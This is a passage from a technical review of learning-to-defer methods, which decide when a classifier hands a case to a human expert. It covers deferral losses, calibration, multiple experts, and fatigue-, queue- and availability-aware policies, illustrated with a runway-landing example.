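The share of unfamiliar inputs is also a guess. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) treats it as unknown, and it can change during a flight. If the aircraft entered haze and 1 frame in 10 became unfamiliar, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Monitors have an easier task when the errors they look for are common. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) tested a monitor for a traffic-sign classifier. The monitor raised an alarm on 4.58% of inputs, and 54.54% of those alarms flagged real errors. So the classifier was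 wrong on at least 2.5% of inputs, which is 25 times the share of unfamiliar inputs in the earlier example.

Another way to avoid needless alarms is to ignore errors that would not endanger the aircraft. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) did this for a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres a second. They estimated the positions and headings from which the vision-based controller would steer the aircraft off the runway, then trained a classifier to recognise camera images from those situations. An alarm switches control to a fallback controller, so a false alarm doesn't interrupt a pilot. They report that the classifier worked better than detectors that use prediction error or uncertainty. The 2023 version of the detector had trouble near the boundary between safe and unsafe situations, where almost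 identical images could lead to opposite outcomes.

### When the deferral rule fails too

A learned deferral rule is itself a trained model, so unfamiliar inputs can mislead it about both the model's accuracy and the human's. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system should therefore switch between deferral policies according to its uncertainty. Pearson's 2024 thesis of the same title describes how this works for fraud detection:

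1. For each class, fraudulent or legitimate, estimate how densely the training examples cover each region of the data.
2. Set a density threshold for each class that a chosen share of held-out examples from that class will meet.
3. For a new case, keep every class whose density at that point meets its threshold.
4. If at least one class remains, let the learned deferral rule choose between the model and the experts.
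5. If no class remains, treat the case as unfamiliar and send it to the expert with the best average record, within the limits of each expert's deferral capacity.

An alternative method in the thesis adjusts gradually, without such a switch. As a case becomes less familiar, the model's probabilities move towards an even split, and the estimate of each expert's accuracy moves towards that expert's overall average.

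Pearson tested both methods on synthetic bank-account applications with simulated experts, adding noise to 20% of the test cases. With five experts deciding 40% of the cases, the cost of errors under heavy noise was 4.83 per 100 cases with switching, 5.48 with the gradual method and 5.89 with ordinary learning to defer. When the noise affected only the numerical features, the costs were 5.06, 4.93 and 5.07 in the same order, too close to rank the methods.

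The results for each policy on its own support switching between them. When experts took 40% or 50% of the cases and the noise was mild, ordinary learning to defer beat sending unfamiliar cases to experts about 94% of the time. Under medium or heavy noise, sending unfamiliar cases to experts did better about 78% of the time. But heavy noise is easy to detect, and switching did better under heavy noise than under light noise (a cost of 4.83 against 5.18), so cases that differ only subtly from the training data would be a harder test.

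*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared learned deferral with uncertainty scores on a large set of eye data, including unfamiliar inputs, and concluded that uncertainty scores may be a promising way to decide when to defer. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposed sending unfamiliar cases straight to humans, but noted that the model may do better than the human on some of them, especially those close to the training data.

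Experiments with simulated experts can't show whether people do better than a model on unfamiliar cases. Pearson's fallback chooses an expert by average accuracy on past cases, few of which are likely to resemble the new one. If fog hides the runway from the camera, it may also hide it from the pilot, whose record in clear weather would then be a poor guide to how well they do in fog.

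## How is a model trained to defer to a particular human?

Learning to defer uses the past decisions of the person who receives the case, whereas confidence thresholds and out-of-distribution scores describe only the model and its inputs. Each training example contains an input x, the correct answer y, and the person's answer m. Engineers use these examples to train a classifier h, which produces the model's answers, and a rejector r, which assigns the case to the person when r(x) = 1 and to the model when r(x) = 0.

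### The deferral loss and its optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag judge the pair by the errors of the whole system:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(X) ≠ Y} · 1{r(X) = 0} + 1{M ≠ Y} · 1{r(X) = 1} ]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The formula counts only the error of whoever makes the decision, the model or the human.

The best rule minimizes the probability of error on each input x. The model's best answer is the most probable class, which is wrong with probability 1 − max over y of P(Y = y | X = x). The human is wrong with probability 1 − P(M = Y | X = x). The rejector should therefore follow the rule from the first section and defer when the human is at least as likely as the model to be right on that input. Replacing the human's probability of error with a constant c gives Chow's rule.

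Suppose the runway classifier's best answer has a 0.80 chance of being right on one kind of image, and the pilot has a 0.85 chance. The system should defer to the pilot, even though the model is fairly confident. On another kind of image, the model's chance is 0.55 and the pilot's is 0.50, so the system should keep the case even though the model is unsure. A confidence threshold of 0.7 makes the wrong choice on both kinds of image. If the two kinds are equally common, the deferral rule is wrong 30% of the time and the threshold 35%. Never deferring and always deferring would each be wrong 32.5% of the time, so the threshold is worse here than having no rejector.

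Mozannar and Sontag also allow an extra cost for consulting the human, which may depend on the input. With an extra cost of 0.10, deferring the first kind of image costs 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, more than the model's 0.20, so the case stays with the model. A designer could raise this extra cost when the aircraft is near the ground, but only if the input x includes the aircraft's height.

### Training with a "defer" class

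Engineers train a network to defer by minimising a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the deferral loss. They can't train on the deferral loss directly. Training makes many small adjustments to the network, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The deferral loss counts errors, so a small adjustment usually changes no decision and leaves the loss the same, and when a decision does change, the loss jumps. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the deferral loss, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function.

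Mozannar and Sontag built the first consistent surrogate for deferral with more than two classes. It works as follows:

1. Give a classifier with K classes one more output, "defer".
2. Apply a softmax to all K + 1 raw scores, which gives p₁ to p_K for the classes and p_⊥ for deferring.
3. For each training example, compute the loss −log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_⊥.
4. Adjust the network to lower the average loss.
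5. In operation, defer if p_⊥ is at least as large as every class output. Otherwise return the class with the largest output.

The first term of the loss is the usual one for training a classifier. The second raises the "defer" output only on examples the human got right. The loss doesn't depend on which wrong answer the human gave on the others.

To see why this leads to the optimal rule, take all examples with the same input x, and write q for the human's chance of being right, P(M = Y | X = x). The average loss on these examples is

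−Σ over y of P(Y = y | X = x) · log p_y − q · log p_⊥.

The weights in front of the logarithms add up to 1 + q. A sum of this form is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight, so p_y = P(Y = y | X = x)/(1 + q) and p_⊥ = q/(1 + q). All the outputs have the same divisor, so comparing them is the same as comparing the probabilities. For the two kinds of runway image, a perfectly trained network would produce these outputs:

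| | "Clear" | "Blocked" | "Defer" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0.80, pilot 0.85 | 0.432 | 0.108 | 0.459 | defer |
| Model 0.55, pilot 0.50 | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.333 | answer "clear" |

Mozannar and Sontag first tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a simulated human who was perfect on some of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. They compared it with a simpler method that trains a classifier and a second network to predict whether the human will be right, then defers if the human's predicted chance of being right is higher than the classifier's confidence in its own answer. Systems trained with the new loss were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and the advantage was larger when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and a human who was perfect on five classes, the new method reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the simpler one. They attribute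 this to training one network instead of two.

A second test used CIFAR-10H, which adds about fifty crowdworkers' labels to each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. To simulate an average annotator, Mozannar and Sontag drew one of these labels at random for each image. This annotator was right 95.2% of the time. The system trained with the new loss was right 96.3% of the time and decided 52% of the images itself. The system that compared confidences was right 95.1% of the time, no better than leaving every image to the annotator, although it decided 79% of the images itself.

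### Estimates above 100%

To get the human's chance of being right, q, from the "defer" output, p_⊥, engineers rearrange p_⊥ = q/(1 + q) into q = p_⊥/(1 − p_⊥). In the first row of the table, p_⊥ is 0.459, so q is 0.459/0.541, or 0.85. But the softmax can output a p_⊥ above one half, which makes q greater than 1. If p_⊥ is 0.6, for example, the formula gives the human a 150% chance of being right.

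In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated a human who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimated probability that the human was right was above 1 on 39.4% of the test images. After they capped these estimates at 1, the expected calibration error was 7.58%.

Their alternative treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question, which gives it the name one-vs-all. With g_k for the raw score of class k and g_⊥ for the raw score of deferring, the loss on one example is

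φ(g_y) + Σ over k ≠ y of φ(−g_k) + φ(s · g_⊥), where φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)),

and s is 1 if the human was right and −1 if not. The human's estimated chance of being right is now 1/(1 + exp(−g_⊥)), which always lies between 0 and 1. For the first kind of runway image, the ideal outputs are simply 0.80, 0.20 and 0.85. This loss is also consistent, and it reduced the calibration error to 3.01%. The price is that the class probabilities no longer have to add up to one.

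The difference was larger on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions. Here the "human" was another neural network, which was right 74% of the time and also received details such as the patient's age. Verma and Nalisnick found that the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of that network's errors was 8.0 with one-vs-all and 26.7 with the softmax loss.

A system can still defer correctly with a miscalibrated estimate, because it only needs to identify whether the human or the model is more likely to be right. Miscalibration matters when someone reads the estimate as a probability or calculates with it. For example, a designer might want to subtract 0.1 from the pilot's estimated chance of being right to allow for a hurried handover, but that adjustment makes no sense if the estimate is 150%.

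### Perfect rules that training fails to find

Consistency assumes a model that can represent any function, but real models have limits. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest limited case, in which the classifier and the rejector each divide the inputs with a single straight boundary. They generated data for which a pair of this kind makes no errors, and found that training with the consistent losses did not find it.

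They also proved that even when a perfect pair of classifier and rejector exists, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless the problem classes NP and RP are the same. Most computer scientists believe they are different. The proof uses a human who always answers "no", so the system answers "yes" only where the rejector keeps the case and the classifier predicts "yes". These cases form the overlap of two regions with straight boundaries, and such overlaps were already known to be hard to learn. Without a human, the task is to find a single straight boundary, which is easy when one separates the two classes perfectly.

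One problem with Mozannar and Sontag's loss is that it penalises a model for putting low probability on the correct class even when the model rightly defers to the human. Suppose the human got an example right, and the network puts 0.98 on "defer" and 0.01 on the correct class. The system defers and is right, but the loss is 4.6. It would drop to 1.4 if the network split its output equally between "defer" and the correct class. A model with limited capacity therefore uses some of it on cases that the human handles well.

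Mozannar and colleagues proposed this loss instead:

−2 log(p_y + 1{m = y} · p_⊥).

When the human is right, the network can lower the loss by answering correctly, by deferring, or by any mixture of the two. In the example, the loss is only 0.02. If the model can represent a classifier and a deferral rule that together make no errors, minimising this loss finds them, a property called realizable consistency. The hardness result still applies because the loss can have several local minima, and training may stop at one that isn't the lowest. In 2023, the researchers did not know whether the loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense.

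On simulated data with a perfect pair, the new loss reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for one-vs-all and 89.1% for the Mozannar–Sontag loss. A loss based on the original proposal by Madras and colleagues did better, at 99.2%, but on CIFAR-10 with a simulated human it reached only 55.0%, compared with 79.5% for the new loss. Mozannar and colleagues also wrote an exact search for straight boundaries, though it becomes too slow on large datasets. On 1,000 noisy examples, where the best possible error was 7.5%, the search had an error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new loss and 21.4% for the best earlier method.

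### Results with recorded human answers

The same study compared the methods on nine tasks with answers from real people. In the table, "both confidences" means that the model or the human decides, whichever is more confident. "Model's confidence" is selective prediction, where the human decides the cases the model rejects. The figures are the accuracy of the whole system in percent.

| Task | New loss | One-vs-all | Both confidences | Model's confidence |
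|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 67.0 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.9 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Hate speech | 92.4 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Noisy photographs, level 80 | 91.2 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| Noisy photographs, level 95 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| Noisy photographs, level 110 | 80.2 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 80.9 |
| Noisy photographs, level 125 | 75.5 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
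| X-rays: collapsed lung | 97.6 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| X-rays: airspace opacity | 91.3 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 89.9 |

Selective prediction, which uses the model's confidence alone, gave the best result on four of the nine tasks. Mozannar and colleagues recommend comparing both confidences as the first method to try and describe it as better than selective prediction, but it was better on only three of the nine. Most of the gaps are small. The photographs come from a set of about 1,200, and a fifth of them were used for testing, so one image changes the accuracy on a test split by about 0.4 points.

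Estimating where a person errs helps only if the errors follow a pattern that the model can recognise from the input. The trained rules had a clear advantage with the simulated humans, whose patterns were very clear, such as being perfect on five classes and guessing on the rest. The people in these datasets may have had much weaker patterns, so the table doesn't show that modelling the human is pointless.

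In the hate speech and X-ray tasks, the correct answer is also a consensus of several annotators, and the "human" answer comes from one of those annotators, chosen at random. The human therefore helped decide what counts as correct, which probably makes them look more accurate than an outsider would. Mozannar and colleagues describe a better arrangement, in which three or more radiologists agree on the correct answer and a different radiologist gives the human one.

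### Training a rejector for an existing model

The losses above train the classifier and rejector together. In two-stage training, engineers train the classifier as usual, then freeze it and train only the rejector. This suits a landing system whose network has already been extensively tested, because the network does not change.

A frozen classifier can't specialise in the cases where the human is weak. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) calculates the worst-case loss of accuracy from this. The result depends on the VC dimensions of the classifier (d_h) and the rejector (d_r). A model's VC dimension measures its flexibility as the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. For any choice of model types, there is some task and some human for which two-stage training gives an error rate at least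 1/(d_h + 1) higher than joint training. With the best choice of model types, the difference is never more than d_r/d_h. A linear classifier with 30 input features has a VC dimension of 31, so its worst-case loss of accuracy is at least 1/32, or about 3 percentage points. For a large neural network, this lower limit is close to zero. A flexible enough classifier may not need any information about the human during training, although the rejector still does.

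Two-stage training also makes better use of scarce human decisions. A hospital may have 100,000 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses but only 2,000 that a particular radiologist has read. Basic joint training can use only those 2,000, while two-stage training can use the other 98,000 for the classifier and the 2,000 for the rejector. Charusaie and colleagues showed that this can give a better guarantee when the model can represent the best possible classifier. Mozannar and Sontag handled the same shortage on CIFAR-10H by training a network to predict the annotator's mistakes and using its predictions where human records were missing.

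A frozen classifier also has an advantage when the human doesn't respond, because joint training can leave a classifier poor at the cases it learned to defer. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add an adjustable term to their loss that makes the classifier learn every case. In an X-ray queue, the weakness stays hidden as long as somebody reads the deferred films. But an autopilot has to keep flying until the pilot takes over, so a jointly trained one would be flying in the conditions it was least prepared for.

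### Choosing between several experts

With several experts, the optimal rule gives each case to whichever of the model and the experts is most likely to be right. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) extended the softmax and one-vs-all losses to this setting by adding a "defer" output for each expert, and proved that both losses remain consistent.

The calibration fault becomes worse with the softmax version, because an error about one expert affects the estimates for the others. If t_j is the output for expert j, that expert's estimated chance of being right is t_j divided by one minus the sum of all the experts' outputs. For two experts who are right 85% and 50% of the time, the ideal outputs are 0.362 and 0.213. If the network overstates the first output as 0.42, the first expert's estimate rises to 114% and the second's rises from 50% to 58%,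 even though the second expert's output hasn't changed. One-vs-all estimates each expert's chance of being right separately.

Verma and colleagues confirmed this with four simulated experts on CIFAR-10. One always guessed, and the other three became steadily better. The softmax system's error about the guessing expert grew almost in step with the skill of the others, while the one-vs-all system's did not. In another test with up to 20 identical experts, the calibration error was about 4.5% with softmax and 2% with one-vs-all. With 20 experts, though, the softmax system was more accurate. On skin lesions and galaxy images, again with simulated experts, the softmax system sometimes did worse than the classifier alone.

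Some organisations can consult several people about one case. In such cases, Verma and colleagues select a group whose size varies with the input and take a majority vote. When only one or two of ten simulated experts were reliable on an image, this method was about 90% accurate, while always asking the five highest-ranked experts was less than 80% accurate.

### The cost of collecting human decisions

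Standard training for several experts needs every expert's answer to every training example. With ten experts and 10,000 examples, that is 100,000 answers. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce this number for two-stage training. Their budget limits questions to experts during training and has nothing to do with the time budget of a handover. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate deferral rules and processes the examples one at a time:

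1. Take an example with a known correct answer, and choose one expert at random.
2. Measure how much the remaining candidate rules disagree about that expert on that example.
3. Ask the expert with a probability equal to the disagreement, and record whether the answer is right.
4. Give the record a weight of one divided by its chance of being collected. With ten experts and a disagreement of 0.5, that chance is 1 in 20, so the record counts 20 times.
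5. Discard the candidate rules that now do clearly worse than the best one, and continue.

The weights correct for the missing answers, so on average the records give the same estimate as a complete set would. As the candidates come to agree, the algorithm collects fewer answers.

DeSalvo and colleagues tested the method on ten public datasets and found about the same accuracy as with every expert's answers. For tasks with two classes and two experts, they report a reduction in queries of "between 35–40%", but this must be the share that remained, because asking at most one of the two experts already removes half of the queries. For the same reason, the method needed less than 4% of the usual number on a letter-recognition task with 26 experts, one for each letter.

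These experts were simulated too. Each was always right on one class and guessed on the others, which makes their strengths unusually easy to learn. The theoretical limit on the number of questions also assumes that, for every example, at least one expert would be right. A group of specialists might nearly meet this assumption, but a single pilot and an autopilot in thick fog might both be wrong. Real experts would also have to answer questions one at a time, in an order that depends on earlier answers, which is easier to arrange with a language model than with a radiologist.

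### The conditions behind the guarantee

The theorems promise the best possible rule for the humans in the training data, in the conditions in which they gave their answers. Everything about the human enters through q, their chance of being right on an input, and q is an average over whatever the input leaves out. If S is the human's state when answering, then

q(x) = Σ over s of P(S = s | X = x) · P(M = Y | X = x, S = s).

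A rule trained on both attentive and busy pilots can fail if the mix changes, just as the first section showed that a rule trained only on attentive pilots can fail. Suppose the pilot's accuracy of 0.85 came from a simulator study in which two thirds of the pilots were following the approach and were right 95% of the time, while the rest were busy and were right 65% of the time. If only one third are following it in service, the average drops to 0.75, below the model's 0.80, but the rejector continues to defer because the images look the same. Some methods supply part of S by adding fatigue and workload to the rule.

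When the margin is narrow, a small change in the human's accuracy can change which decision is right. In this example, a drop of just over 5 points in the pilot's accuracy is enough. Measuring an accuracy of 0.85 to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 200 recorded decisions on that kind of image alone.

The guarantee also rarely applies to one particular person. The annotator in the CIFAR-10H experiment is a mixture of many crowdworkers, so the trained rule fits none of them exactly. If two pilots are right 95% and 65% of the time, a rule trained on their pooled answers uses an accuracy of 80% for both. It would defer to the weaker pilot even when the model has a 78% chance of being right.

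Optimal average accuracy can also hide large differences between groups. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a moderator who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. They measured how much more often tweets in the first group were wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive. The gap was 0.03 for the moderator and 0.23 for the classifier, but 0.45 for a system that deferred by comparing confidences. Their own loss did not significantly reduce the gap.

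Training data is harder to obtain for continuous control. Engineers can show the same X-ray to a model and a radiologist and record both answers. On a real approach, either the autopilot or the pilot completes the landing, so the flight record contains only one of the two outcomes. A simulator can replay the approach and produce both, but the guarantee then applies to pilots in a simulator, who may be expecting a handover.

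## Do deferral policies account for a person's workload, fatigue and availability?

Some deferral policies account for workload, fatigue or availability, but researchers have tested them almost entirely on simulated people or recorded answers. These policies consider the person as well as the input, using information such as how many cases they have already taken, how their recent answers turned out, whether they are on shift, or how long their queue is. They don't treat the human's chance of being right, q, as a fixed average for each input.

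### Fatigue as a count of cases

Zhang and colleagues designed FALCON (fatigue-aware learning to defer via constrained optimisation) to account for how each deferral slightly tires the person and so affects later cases. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time on the first case they take and 70% on the second, while the model has an 80% chance of being right on the first case to arrive and a 50% chance on the next. A rule that compares the expert with the model case by case defers both, for an expected 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 right answers. Deferring only the second, harder case gives 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7.

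To look ahead in this way, FALCON treats a working session as a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, every action earns a reward and influences the next state. In a constrained one, the total of some cost must also stay within limits. FALCON's version has five parts:

- **State:** the current input x and the workload ρ, which is the number of cases the person has taken so far in the session.
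- **Action:** let the model decide, or defer to the human.
- **Change of state:** ρ goes up by 1 after a deferral and otherwise stays the same.
- **Reward:** 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whoever gives it.
- **Constraint:** the share of cases that go to the human must, on average, stay between a lower limit and an upper limit.

If the human's share of cases is limited to between 0.55 and 0.65, for example, the human takes 110 to 130 cases in a session of 200, and coverage is about 40%. The lower limit keeps the person involved even when the model would do better.

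The person's accuracy, w, follows an assumed curve with a warm-up and a decline:

w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) · (ρ/a)², up to ρ = a

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − b)]), after that

Here w₀ is the starting accuracy, w_peak the highest and w_base the lowest. Accuracy peaks after a cases and falls fastest at b cases, and k sets how sharp the decline is. For a 200-case session, one of Zhang and colleagues' example curves has a = 10, b = 75 and k = 0.1. Accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% at 10 cases, then falls to 98% at 50, 85% at 75 and 72% at 100.

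The researchers took the shape of FALCON's fatigue model from psychological research on practice and mental workload, and drew its numbers at random from ranges they chose. They assumed that every deferred case is equally tiring, that cases the model decides itself cause no fatigue, that nobody recovers during a session, and that everybody has recovered by the next one. A pilot who monitors an autopilot for hours might tire without taking over once, but FALCON's count of deferred cases would stay at zero.

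Training works as follows:

1. Draw a random sequence of images and a random fatigue curve, and set ρ to 0.
2. For each image, give the policy the image and ρ, and let it choose the model or the human.
3. If it chooses the human, add 1 to ρ, look up the accuracy on the curve, and generate a right or wrong answer with that probability.
4. After many such sessions, adjust the policy to earn more reward.
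5. If the human's average share of cases is outside the limits, increase the penalty for violating them, and repeat.

In these simulations, the person is equally accurate on every image at a given workload. The tests therefore include fatigue but leave out differences in the person's accuracy across kinds of input, which the standard deferral rule relies on.

### How FALCON performed

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier deferral methods by the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which is the average accuracy of the human and model together as coverage goes from 0% to 100%.

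| Images | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue) | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Flickr10K (photographs sorted by emotion) | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MiceBone (collagen fibres) | 86.1 | 84.6 |

On CIFAR-100, they then varied how quickly the simulated person tired. For the "tuned" columns, they trained every method on the fatigue pattern used in the test. For the other columns, they trained the methods only on the broad range of curves.

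| Simulated person | FALCON, tuned | Best earlier, tuned | FALCON, untuned | Best earlier, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly tires | 79.6 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Tires normally | 76.9 | 73.1 | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Tires quickly | 72.4 | 67.4 | 71.7 | 67.5 |

With tuning, FALCON led by 0.8 points for the person who hardly tired and by 5 points for the one who tired quickly. When the person stayed accurate throughout, sharing the work had no clear advantage over leaving it all to either the human or the model.

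The quick-tiring person's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps, while the classifier alone was right 65% of the time. The lower workload limit can reduce accuracy in such a case. At 40% coverage, the person must take about 110 of the 200 cases, so roughly the last 30 go to someone who is right less than half the time.

A memory of earlier cases was not enough on its own to produce the gains. When Zhang and colleagues added the same type of memory network to an ordinary deferral method, without the decision process, the method improved when the human took few cases and got worse when the human took many.

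FALCON uses only the image and the case count, not whether the person's answers were right, so after 50 cases it treats an exhausted person the same as a fresh one. Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage that nobody has to measure each person's fatigue curve. The results partly support them, since tuning improved FALCON by less than a point, but the tuned and untuned tests both used fatigue curves from the same formula.

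Zhang and colleagues also ran a test under the heading "Real-world Human Studies". They simulated a person whose performance on the colon images followed a curve published in 1997, in which radiologists' performance fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did best. No radiologist took part in this test, and the curve was close to one of Zhang and colleagues' own simulated patterns. They acknowledge that they relied on simulated performance throughout.

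### Fatigue inferred from recent answers

Mou and colleagues use the person's recent results instead of a fatigue formula. Their rejector contains a recurrent network that carries forward a summary of past cases. For each new case, the network takes in the input and whether the person's latest checked answer was right. When the model decides a case, there is no human answer to check, so the rejector reuses the last result.

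Even a few results can help determine whether a person is tired. Suppose a person is right 95% of the time when fresh and 80% when tired, and that both states are equally likely at first. One wrong answer raises the chance that they are tired from 50% to 80%, while ten right answers in a row would instead lower it from 50% to about 15%.

Mou and colleagues tested their method on simulated experts, but based some of the changes in the experts' accuracy on real people. In the CIFAR-10H records, they found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of their sessions to the second. They gave simulated experts accuracy curves from CIFAR-10H annotators. For the other two tasks, they simulated a radiologist's drift over a working week and used invented patterns for hate speech. They report that their method was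 more accurate than ordinary learning to defer on all three tasks.

The method depends on finding out quickly whether the person was right. A hospital may wait weeks to confirm a diagnosis, and a pilot might not take over on most flights. Mou and colleagues did test the method with feedback that was late, wrong or missing. If the system stops deferring to a tired person, it also stops collecting evidence that they have recovered.

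### A limit on each expert's share

An organisation may simply limit how many cases each person receives. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), by Alves, Leitão and colleagues, sets a separate limit for each expert. Its method estimates beforehand how likely each expert is to make a mistake, then chooses assignments that keep the cost of errors low within those limits. The human variables are each expert's past accuracy and fixed case limit.

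Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, worked out the best rule when each agent, human or machine, must receive a fixed share of cases in the long run. It gives each case to the agent a with the largest value of

μ_a(x) − λ_a,

where μ_a(x) is the agent's chance of being right on input x and λ_a is a price for using up its capacity.

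Suppose a hospital assigns a radiologist exactly 10% of its X-rays. The radiologist is 30 percentage points more likely than the model to be right on 5% of the films and 15 points more likely on another 10%, while the model is better on the rest. The standard rule would defer the 15% of films on which the radiologist is better. With the share fixed at 10%, the radiologist should get all of the first group and half of the second, which raises the threshold for deferring from zero to a 15-point advantage. If the hospital set the share at 20%, the radiologist would also have to take some films on which the model is better.

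In operation, neither the accuracies nor the prices are known, so the system learns the accuracies from results and replaces each price with a running tally, Q. After each case,

Q ← max(0, Q + 1 − α) if the agent received the case, and Q ← max(0, Q − α) if not,

where α is the agent's target share. The system subtracts η · Q from the agent's estimated accuracy, and Wu and colleagues mostly set η to 0.5. If the radiologist's target is 10% and the tally starts at zero, one film raises it to 0.9 and lowers the radiologist's score on the next film by 0.45. The tally measures only how far the radiologist is above the target, so it cannot distinguish a tired radiologist from a rested one.

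Wu and colleagues tested the method on recorded answers from a human annotator who had classified noisy photographs, with an image network as the other agent. At every division of work they tried, assigning cases based on the input produced fewer errors than assigning the same shares at random. In a separate test with two linear classifiers trained on images from different hospitals, the error rate was about 23% when each classifier took half of the cases, compared with 16% for a rule without limits that was fitted in advance to all of the test data. Having to learn the agents' abilities during the task therefore accounted for many of the errors. Nobody received cases live in either experiment, so the results don't show how people respond to such a policy.

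### Experts who come and go

A limit on someone's share is no help when that person has gone home. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, supply the system with a list of available experts along with each input. The system then works as follows:

1. Score every possible answer and every expert on the list.
2. Choose the option with the highest score, or occasionally a random one.
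3. Find out whether the chosen answer was right, but nothing about the others.
4. Adjust the scores and continue.

The random choices let the system detect when an expert has improved or declined. Dang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the system's total excess loss over T cases, compared with the best fixed rule, grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average excess loss per case therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many cases.

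The main test used 100,000 news articles on four topics and three simulated experts. Each expert was always right about two topics and guessed on the others. In the hardest version, the experts changed specialities during the test and were available only some of the time. The system still chose experts who were mostly right on the articles they received. In another test, using recorded human labels from CIFAR-10H, the system was more accurate than a method based on confidence.

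The random choices would be unacceptable in a cockpit. With the settings for the news test, half of the first 400 decisions were random, as were about 3% at the end. A random decision could give any answer or defer to any available expert.

The system also needs data on who is available. A hospital can take this from its staff rota, but a rota would not show when the pilot of a light aircraft is busy with the radio, because the pilot is on duty for the whole flight.

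### Reviewers with a queue

A reviewer who is on shift may still have other cases waiting. Saketos and colleagues make each deferral more expensive as the queue grows. Their system defers when the model's chance of being right is below

1 − M(b)/c_e,

where c_e is the penalty for an error and M(b) is the full cost of deferring one more case when b are already waiting. M(b) includes the cost of the review and the extra waiting that the new case will cause.

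In their main experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. A question arrived every round, the reviewer had a 35% chance of finishing a case each round, and the queue held at most eight. In the final round, where the thresholds are easiest to calculate, the system should defer with an empty queue if the model has less than a 69% chance of being right. The threshold drops to 35% with four cases waiting and 9% with seven. When the queue is full, the model has to answer.

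The system starts with no data on how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and it gets data only from deferred cases, after the reviewer has finished them. If it used the average result so far, a few lucky answers could make it stop deferring at some confidence level, and it would then get no more data there to correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy. In their 100,000-question experiment, the formula gives an estimate of only 15% after the model gets nine of the first ten reviewed answers right, and 68% after it gets 90 of 100 right.

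They tested this on Qwen language models answering mathematical and medical questions, and measured confidence by how often 20 generated answers agreed. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. On those questions, a version of the algorithm that took agreement at face value had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best version.

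The experiment used real language models, but the queue was simulated and the reviewers never made mistakes. The penalty for waiting is also the same per case in every round, so there is no point after which a decision comes too late. That may suit a support desk, but when an aircraft is approaching to land, a short delay may do almost no harm until the aircraft is too low for the pilot to take over safely.

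### Whether the person is paying attention

Whether a person can take over depends partly on whether they know what is going on, which a staff rota or queue length doesn't show. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) includes this awareness in a model of control that passes between an operator and an automatic controller. It represents the operator's mind as a separate Markov decision process and marks the states in which the operator can take over. For a remotely operated robot arm or a partly automated vehicle, these might be the states in which the operator is aware of the system's state and not busy with another task. Outside events, such as new work, can move the operator from one state to another, as can a request from the system for more attention.

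This allows a policy to prepare the person before handing over. In the invented example from the first section, the pilot was following the approach 60% of the time, and an immediate handover succeeded 77% of the time. If requesting the pilot's attention first raised the 60% to 90%, the handover would succeed 90.5% of the time, as long as the delay did no harm. It is difficult to know which state the operator is in, because somebody has to supply the probabilities that the model uses.

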